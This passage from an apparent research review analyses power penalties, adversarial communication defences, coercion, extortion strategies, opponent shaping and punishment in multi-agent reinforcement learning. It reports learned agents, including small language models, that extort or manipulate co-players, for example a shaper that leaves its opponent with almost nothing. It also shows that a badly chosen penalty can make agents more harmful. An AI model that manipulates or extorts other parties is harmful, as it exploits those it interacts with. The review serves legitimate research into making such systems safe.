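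It isn't clear why the penalty helps. In the paper's formal model, a lost message arrives as zero, so it can't influence the receiver. Any remaining correlation between the message sent and the receiver's action must come from something else, such as an event both agents saw. The penalty may therefore make agents act more independently of each other rather than teach them to distrust bad messages.

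*Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the tendency of learned communication to concentrate in a few channels. In T2MAC, a method that learns which agents should exchange messages, 30% of the channels carried nearly 70% of the traffic. The paper's method, DMAC, trains an adversary to lower the team's reward while blocking as few channels as possible, so the adversary learns to find the channels the team depends on most. The team then retrains with those channels blocked and learns to use others.

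In testing, the retrained teams faced an attacker that had learned to send the most damaging messages it could. The table gives success rates for T2MAC and includes AME, an earlier defence that combines decisions based on several random subsets of the messages.

| Task | No attack, T2MAC | No attack, with DMAC | Attack, T2MAC | Attack, with AME | Attack, with DMAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II, 9 agents | 81.2% | 83.7% | 27.8% | 37.6% | 60.4% |
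| Navigation, 7 agents | 87.4% | 89.5% | 30.1% | 42.4% | 62.7% |
| Traffic junction, 10 agents | 91.7% | 93.8% | 45.8% | 50.8% | 70.4% |
| Pursuit, 8 agents | 88.6% | 90.7% | 37.9% | 40.5% | 66.3% |

DMAC trains only against blocked channels, but it also protects against false messages. This weakens the argument that agents must train on harmful messages to resist them, although DMAC's blocking is targeted rather than random. DMAC also slightly improved performance when nobody attacked, unlike the cautious strategy in Red-Door-Blue-Door. DMAC's teams have seven to ten members, so the same information can often travel by several routes, while the blue agent has only one source. The results have no error estimates, and attacks still lower DMAC's success rate by 23 to 27 percentage points.

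DMAC also makes power less concentrated, which an average of power over co-players would not show. In StarCraft, the busiest channel's frequency of use fell from 47.3 to 42.5 and the quietest channel's rose from 8.2 to 15.2, while the average hardly changed.

*Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (Pina, De Silva and Artaud, 2026) regularizes messages so that they carry more information about future states, and tests teams with compressed messages and lossy channels. More informative messages could make a team more efficient, but they also give the receiver more reason to rely on them, and a penalty on communicative power would discourage that reliance.

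*Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) protects the parameter updates that agents exchange while they learn. Each agent passes on the updates it receives from its neighbours, so another agent can receive the same update by several routes and compare the copies. If an attacker can corrupt only one of three routes, the receiver can identify the altered copy because the other two match. This comparison detects tampering along the way, but it doesn't detect false information that the original sender gives to everyone. Those copies all match, which would make the receiver more confident in the false information.

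## Coercion, threats and punishment when interests differ

On a team with a shared reward, an agent that harms a teammate also harms itself. In a mixed-motive game, where the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict, one agent can gain by harming another or by threatening to. A power penalty can limit what threats achieve, but it can also make agents give up mutually beneficial cooperation.

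### Having power and using it

Kiener's encyclopedia article *Coercion* defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions, which distinguishes it from persuasion and manipulation. According to Anderson's *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (2010), most philosophers who have written on the subject since the 1960s follow Robert Nozick, who roughly identified coercion with using threats to put pressure on another person's will. *Coercion as enforcement* defends an older approach, which starts from the coercer's ability to prevent actions through force or threats backed by force.

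Li and Dennis's power metric is closer to the older approach because it measures an ability. The worker next to the factory's main switch always has that ability, but it coerces the others only when it uses its position, for instance by threatening to stop the line unless they hand over some of their output.

Exploitation means taking an unfair share of what the agents produce together, and it doesn't require a threat. In Cleanup, for example, an agent exploits the others by eating apples while they do all the river cleaning.

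### How much a threat can extract

Li and Dennis don't discuss threats, but their definition implies a limit on them. In the smaller Attack-Defense game, an agent that plays X earns 3, but the co-player can reduce this to 0 by attacking. Suppose the co-player threatens to attack unless the agent pays it. Refusing would leave the agent with 0, so it would pay anything up to 3. If the agent plays Y, it earns 2 whatever the co-player does, so it has no reason to pay.

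In general, a single harmful step by the co-player harms the agent by no more than the co-player's power over it, so the agent would never give up more than that to avoid the step. Reducing this power therefore reduces the most that the co-player can extract with a one-step threat.

The actual payment may be much smaller. If the agent can switch from X to Y after hearing the demand, it can refuse and still get 2, so it would pay at most 1. It may also doubt the threat, because attacking would reduce the co-player's payoff from 3 to 0. If it can't switch and thinks there is an even chance that the co-player will attack, it would pay at most 1.5.

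The limit assumes that the agent knows what the co-player can do. An ethics course handout on Nozick, *Coercion* (2026), points out that a successful bluff coerces its target even though the bluffer cannot carry out the threat. An agent playing Y might pay if a false message convinced it that it could lose 3. A measure of power that covers messages, like the one Piazza and colleagues propose, could count this loss, because a bluff is a harmful message.

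The limit also covers only threats of a single harmful step. The supplier in the earlier example has no measured power because the others keep a three-hour stock of parts, but it could demand up to 42 items by threatening to stop for ten hours.

### Who should carry the penalty

Li and Dennis penalize the agent that is exposed to harm. When the penalty makes this agent switch from X to Y in the Attack-Defense game, its return falls from 3 to 2, while a co-player that keeps playing X still gets 3. The potential victim therefore bears the whole loss from protecting itself. This is practical when different companies build the agents, even if it seems unfair, because each designer can change only its own agent's objective.

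A designer who controls the co-player could instead subtract λ times the co-player's power over others from its reward. If power is defined as in Li and Dennis, this penalty can make the co-player more harmful. The table shows the co-player's options when the ego agent plays X.

| Co-player's action | Co-player's reward | Ego agent's return | Co-player's power | Co-player's penalized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
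| X | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 − 3λ |
| Y | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 − 3λ |
| Z (attack) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With λ above 1, attacking gives the co-player its highest score, because a co-player that is already doing its worst has no measured power.

The threshold can be lower. Suppose a co-player can steal up to four items, but each theft lowers its own reward by half a unit because the effort outweighs the item's value. Without a penalty, it steals nothing. With λ above 0.5, it steals all four, because losing 2 units is better than a penalty of 4λ. In longer games, the penalties add up. If two agents will each receive a prize of 10, and the co-player could destroy both prizes at any of 20 steps, it destroys them immediately if λ is above 0.05.

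### Baselines for measuring harm

One way to avoid this problem is to penalize the range between the best and worst outcomes the co-player could cause for the ego agent. When the ego agent plays X, the range is 3 whether or not the co-player attacks, so attacking no longer reduces the penalty. But the range also counts the ability to help, so a co-player that could give the ego agent 10 units but never does would have a range of 10.

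The range also works poorly in longer games. In the example with the two prizes, if the co-player destroys them at the first step, there is nothing left to lose at the other 19 steps. The total penalty drops from 200λ to at most 10λ, so the co-player still prefers to destroy the prizes when λ is above about 0.053.

A fixed reference policy works better. The penalty is λ times any shortfall in the ego agent's return compared with what it would have received if the co-player had followed the reference policy. This is similar to disempowerment, which compares an assistant with a reference assistant. If the reference policy in the Attack-Defense game is to play X, the co-player scores 3 for playing X and −3λ for attacking. Extracting a payment of d through a threat gains the co-player d but incurs a penalty of λd, so it is unprofitable when λ is above 1. However, the penalty doesn't discourage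 a co-player from holding power that it never uses, so it gives no protection if the co-player breaks down or an intruder takes it over.

Philosophers disagree about a similar choice of baseline. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* notes that accounts focused on the victim usually compare the victim's situation after a threat with a baseline. Nozick's baseline is the normal course of events. A handout on Harry Frankfurt from the same ethics course, also titled *Coercion* (2026), describes his objection that a merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than before, but has made them a worse offer, not a threat. Frankfurt instead proposed a "subtraction baseline", which removes the proposer's contribution.

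The same difficulty arises with reference policies. If a co-player that normally lends the ego agent a tool asks for payment, the request looks like harm when the reference policy is to lend, but like an offer when it is never to lend. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, the philosopher Wertheimer held that several baselines are useful and that the choice depends on what is at issue. A designer would have to choose before training, and agents would learn to exploit whatever the reference policy allows.

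### How the penalty can end cooperation

Li and Dennis write that agents often benefit from limiting others' power over them, whether their interests align, conflict or are mixed. They also say balancing power is critical in social dilemmas, games where each agent gains by being selfish but all do better if everyone cooperates. Applying their penalty to the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known example, shows how limiting power can work against cooperation.

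Two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. They earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. In a single round, each agent earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. If the agents play indefinitely with a discount factor of 0.9, they can sustain cooperation by retaliating, for instance by defecting forever after any defection.

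The following calculation is not from Li and Dennis's paper. It discounts power at the same rate as reward, as their PRIM algorithm does.

1. If both agents always cooperate, each has a return of 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30.
2. If the co-player defects once, the ego agent earns 0 in that round and 1 in every later round, for a return of 9. The co-player's power is therefore 30 − 9 = 21 in every round.
3. The discounted sum of this power is 210, so cooperating scores 30 − 210λ.
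4. If the ego agent defects instead, it earns 5 and then 1 in every later round, for a return of 14. The co-player could have reduced the 5 to 1 by defecting in the same round, so its power is 4. Afterwards both agents defect and neither has any power. Defecting therefore scores 14 − 4λ.

Defecting is better once λ exceeds 16/206, or about 0.078. The penalty has then reduced the agent's task return from 30 to 14. Between 0.078 and about 0.095, both agents would still score higher if they could keep cooperating than if they always defected, but neither has a reason to cooperate.

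Of the 21 units of power, 3 come from the loss in the current round and 18 from the loss of future cooperation. Shorter retaliation would reduce the latter. In the next table, both agents defect for a fixed number of rounds after any defection and then return to cooperating.

| Length of retaliation | Power in each cooperative round | Cooperation fails above λ of about |
|---|---|---|
| 2 rounds | 6.4 | 0.106 |
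| 3 rounds | 7.9 | 0.125 |
| 4 rounds | 9.2 | 0.125 |
| Permanent | 21 | 0.078 |

One round of retaliation doesn't deter defection even without a penalty, because a single defection yields 30.2 instead of 30. Three or four rounds work best, but no length sustains cooperation when λ is much above 0.125. Forgiveness reduces an agent's loss when a co-player defects, but it also weakens the deterrent against defection.

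These thresholds depend on the payoffs and the discount factor. They are low because the penalty applies in every round of a long relationship. Li and Dennis used a λ of 0.25 in their first Overcooked experiment, a value that would end cooperation in every row of the table.

### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Retaliation can also support an unfair division of the rewards. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, describe strategies with which one player ensures that its gain over mutual defection is a fixed multiple of the other's. With the payoffs used above, an extortioner with a factor of χ enforces

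> extortioner's average score − 1 = χ × (other player's average score − 1)

To do this, the extortioner only needs to remember the last round. At a factor of 3, one such strategy is:

| Last round | Payoffs (extortioner, other) | Probability that the extortioner cooperates next |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3, 3 | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 0, 5 | 1/2 |
| Only the other player cooperated | 5, 0 | 7/26 |
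| Both defected | 1, 1 | 0 |

Suppose the extortioner's probability of cooperating counts as 1 in a round where it cooperated and 0 in a round where it defected. The probabilities in the table differ from these values by −4/26, −13/26, 7/26 and 0 in the four cases. Each change is 1/26 of the difference between the extortioner's payoff above 1 and three times the other player's payoff above 1. The changes must average zero in the long run, because a probability can't keep rising or falling. The payoff difference therefore also averages zero, whatever the other player does. Press and Dyson derive this result with determinants, so they call these zero-determinant strategies.

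The other player's best response is to cooperate in every round. It then averages about 1.91, while the extortioner averages 3.73. In simulations with a factor of 5, Press and Dyson let the other player improve its own score in small steps. In all ten runs they plotted, it ended up cooperating fully, with the extortioner's score reaching 3.94 and its own reaching 1.59. They didn't prove that this always happens. Raising the factor helps the extortioner less and less, because its score can't exceed 13/3. It also shrinks the other player's gain from cooperating towards zero.

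A player that understands the extortioner's strategy can refuse to cooperate, which hurts both players, in the hope that the extortioner will lower its demand. Press and Dyson note that refusing is futile if the extortioner has fixed its strategy and "gone to lunch". An agent with a frozen policy has also fixed its strategy, so its threat to keep defecting is credible.

People also give in to extortion under some conditions. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, human subjects played against computer programs. When the games were long enough and the subjects knew their opponent was a computer, extortionate programs earned more than generous ones. More than half of the extortionate programs had an average score above that of mutual cooperation.

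Whether the extorted player has lost anything depends on the baseline. It earns 0.91 more per round than under mutual defection, but 1.09 less than under mutual cooperation.

One-step power barely distinguishes extortioners from fair partners. Suppose the ego agent always cooperates and the discount factor is 0.9. An extortioner with an extortion factor of 3 then has an average power of about 4. A fair partner that plays tit-for-tat, copying the other player's last move, has a power of 3. Two fair partners that would each retaliate permanently against a defection have a power of 21 over each other. A penalty large enough to discourage an agent from submitting to extortion could therefore also discourage it from cooperating fairly.

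### Agents that shape how others learn

Press and Dyson worked out their strategies mathematically, but agents can also learn to extort. An ordinary learning agent treats its co-players as a fixed part of the environment. Opponent shaping instead trains an agent to account for how its behaviour affects what its co-players learn.

LOLA, introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), started this line of research. As *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) explains, a LOLA agent optimizes its result against the policy the opponent will have after one more learning step, rather than against the opponent's current policy. Because the opponent's learning step depends on how the LOLA agent behaves now, the agent can choose behaviour that teaches the opponent to cooperate.

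The original experiments used a prisoner's dilemma in which all payoffs are zero or negative. Mutual cooperation gives each agent −1 per round and mutual defection gives each −2. The table shows the average payoffs per round when the agents can calculate their learning steps exactly.

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner and ordinary learner | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and ordinary learner | −1.28 | −1.54 |
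| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| LOLA and an agent that expects LOLA | −1.14 | −1.17 |

The LOLA agent earns more than the ordinary learner, but the ordinary learner also earns more than it would with another ordinary learner. Two LOLA agents mostly learn tit-for-tat. An agent designed to anticipate LOLA gains nothing by it, which is some evidence against an arms race, though only in this one game.

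LOLA assumes that its opponent is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without being shaped in return. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, explain that LOLA agents still cooperate when they look only a few learning steps ahead, because the opponent each one imagines stays close to the real one, which is also trying to extort. When they look many steps ahead, the imagined opponent becomes an ordinary learner that is easy to exploit, so the two agents try to extort each other and both do badly.

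Meulemans and colleagues found that agents trained only against ordinary learners learned to extort them, even if they started by always defecting. When two trained extortioners played each other, both became cooperative, because each rewarded the other for cooperating more. A mixed group of ordinary learners and shaping agents also learned to cooperate, but a group of only shaping agents stayed in mutual defection.

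Similar behaviour appeared in a two-player version of Cleanup, where an agent can freeze its opponent for several steps. The shaping agents got ordinary learners to do more of the cleaning. The ordinary learners still earned more than they did with partners trained by earlier methods, and the total reward was also larger.

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) obtained cooperation without building in a model of how opponents learn. Its agents are sequence models, which can adapt to an opponent during a 100-round game without changing their parameters. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies, without being told which kind of opponent it faced. The agents learned to work out an opponent's strategy and respond to it. This made them open to extortion, and a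 new agent trained against a frozen copy of one of them learned to take a larger share of the reward.

When two extortioners trained together, they moved towards cooperation, as in the earlier study. Agents in the full mixed population also learned to cooperate, but they learned to defect when Weis and colleagues removed the fixed strategies or told the agents who their opponents were. These results come from ten random seeds and a single game, the prisoner's dilemma.

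In both studies, being open to extortion was part of how agents learned to cooperate. A penalty that made agents refuse any exposure might protect them from extortion but also leave them stuck in mutual defection. Neither study tested such a penalty.

Shaping can also leave its target worse off than mutual defection. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained pairs of small language models to play repeated games. The opponent updated its parameters after every 20-round episode, while the shaper updated only after five episodes and had a running count of past outcomes, so it could learn how its behaviour changed the opponent over time.

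| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper first cooperated often enough to keep its opponent cooperating, then gradually stopped. The opponent ended with almost nothing, although it could have earned at least 1 per round by defecting. In chicken, where two players on a collision course each want the other to swerve, the shaper did not swerve and its opponent learned to give way. In the stag hunt, where both players do best if they coordinate, shaping benefited both. The effect of shaping also depended on the shaper's rewards. When Garcia Segura and colleagues changed these to favour mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper taught its opponent to cooperate and the opponent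 earned 2.86.

All these results come from one model with 2 billion parameters, and the shaping experiments used five random seeds. The agents could choose only from a fixed set of actions and couldn't negotiate in words.

Li and Dennis's measure would miss most of the harm in the prisoner's dilemma. It holds the ego agent's policy fixed, but shaping changes that policy over many updates. By the end of training, the shaper almost always defects while its opponent cooperates, so the shaper is already doing nearly all the harm it can and has almost no power by this measure. A penalty could help earlier, when the opponent still has reward to lose, by giving it a reason to stop cooperating.

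*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes Advantage Alignment, a newer method that extends shaping to more than two agents, continuous actions and partial observations. It adds a term to an agent's training signal that multiplies how well the agent has done so far by how much its current action benefits the others. This term increases the signal for helping others when the agent has done well and for harming them when it has done badly. The agent thus learns to reward and retaliate, both of which require some power over the others.

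### Punishment that supports cooperation

Retaliation by defecting hurts everyone in a group, including members who cooperated. Punishment aimed at one agent avoids this, but it usually lowers the punisher's own reward. Each agent would prefer that another agent punish, so punishment creates a social dilemma of its own.

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, propose a method called APC, which works as follows.

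1. Each agent trains a network to predict which actions by another agent would most reduce its own reward. This resembles the learned adversary in PRIM, but APC uses it to identify defection.
2. If the other agent takes an action to which the network gives an above-average probability, APC counts it as a defection. The fine is larger for actions with higher probabilities.
3. The punisher pays a cost in proportion to the fine.
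4. If past punishment hasn't reduced the other agent's defections, APC punishes it less often.

In a public goods game, five agents each decide whether to put 1 unit into a common pool, which triples and is then divided equally. Each unit contributed returns only 0.6 to the contributor, a net loss of 0.4. If each of the other four agents fines a non-contributor more than 0.1, contributing becomes the better choice. In the experiments, all agents cooperated when the maximum fine was at least 0.3, even if punishing cost as much as 1.4.

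Tang and colleagues also tested APC in four grid games with 2 to 12 agents. The table gives the group's total reward from the game itself, over five random seeds.

| Method | Coin Game | Snowdrift | Stag hunt | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APC | 24.6 | 119.6 | 19.0 | 439.3 |
| APC with an untrained defection network | 0.0 | 31.8 | 0.0 | 60.6 |
| APC that always punishes defection | 24.6 | 119.5 | 19.0 | 438.8 |

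Identifying defection correctly was essential. Adjusting the frequency of punishment made almost no difference when every agent used APC, because the agents soon stopped defecting and there was little left to punish. The adjustment did matter against opponents that always defected, because it stopped the agent from losing reward on punishment that had no effect.

In all four games, APC learned faster or reached a higher reward than the other methods. LOLA and the social influence reward, for instance, reduced selfish behaviour in the Coin Game but didn't eliminate it. The comparison favours APC, though, because its formula sets when agents punish, whereas agents using most of the other methods had to learn to punish even though punishing lowered their own reward. The results are good evidence that punishment can sustain cooperation in these games, but weaker evidence that self-interested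 agents would choose to punish. Tang and colleagues also set the fine in each game to offset what an agent could gain by defecting, and a designer may not know that gain in advance.

APC defines defection as whatever harms the punisher. In these games, stopping that harm also increases the group's reward, but this isn't true in general. If one agent demanded an unfair share and another refused, the refusal would reduce the first agent's reward, and APC could fine the agent that refused. The same mechanism could therefore enforce extortion as well as cooperation.

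Li and Dennis's measure doesn't separate these uses either. In the public goods game, a co-player that withholds its contribution reduces a contributor's reward by 0.6. If the co-player could also impose a fine of 0.7, the size Tang and colleagues used in that game, its power would rise to 1.3. The contributor's regularization penalty would more than double, even if the co-player only fined agents that didn't contribute.

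### Tests of the penalty in mixed-motive games

Li and Dennis didn't test the penalty in games where one agent can gain by harming another. Their larger Attack-Defense game comes closest because the two players' payoffs can differ, but neither player gains by attacking. Piazza and colleagues tested penalized agents against hostile or competing agents, but they measured whether the penalized agents could withstand harmful messages, not whether the penalty reduced extortion or preserved cooperation.

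The shaping experiments could be used to test both. Garcia Segura and colleagues' set-up could show whether a learner with a power penalty still ends up with 0.10 per round against a shaper. The mixed population in Weis and colleagues' study could show how large the penalty can be before agents that would otherwise cooperate start to defect.
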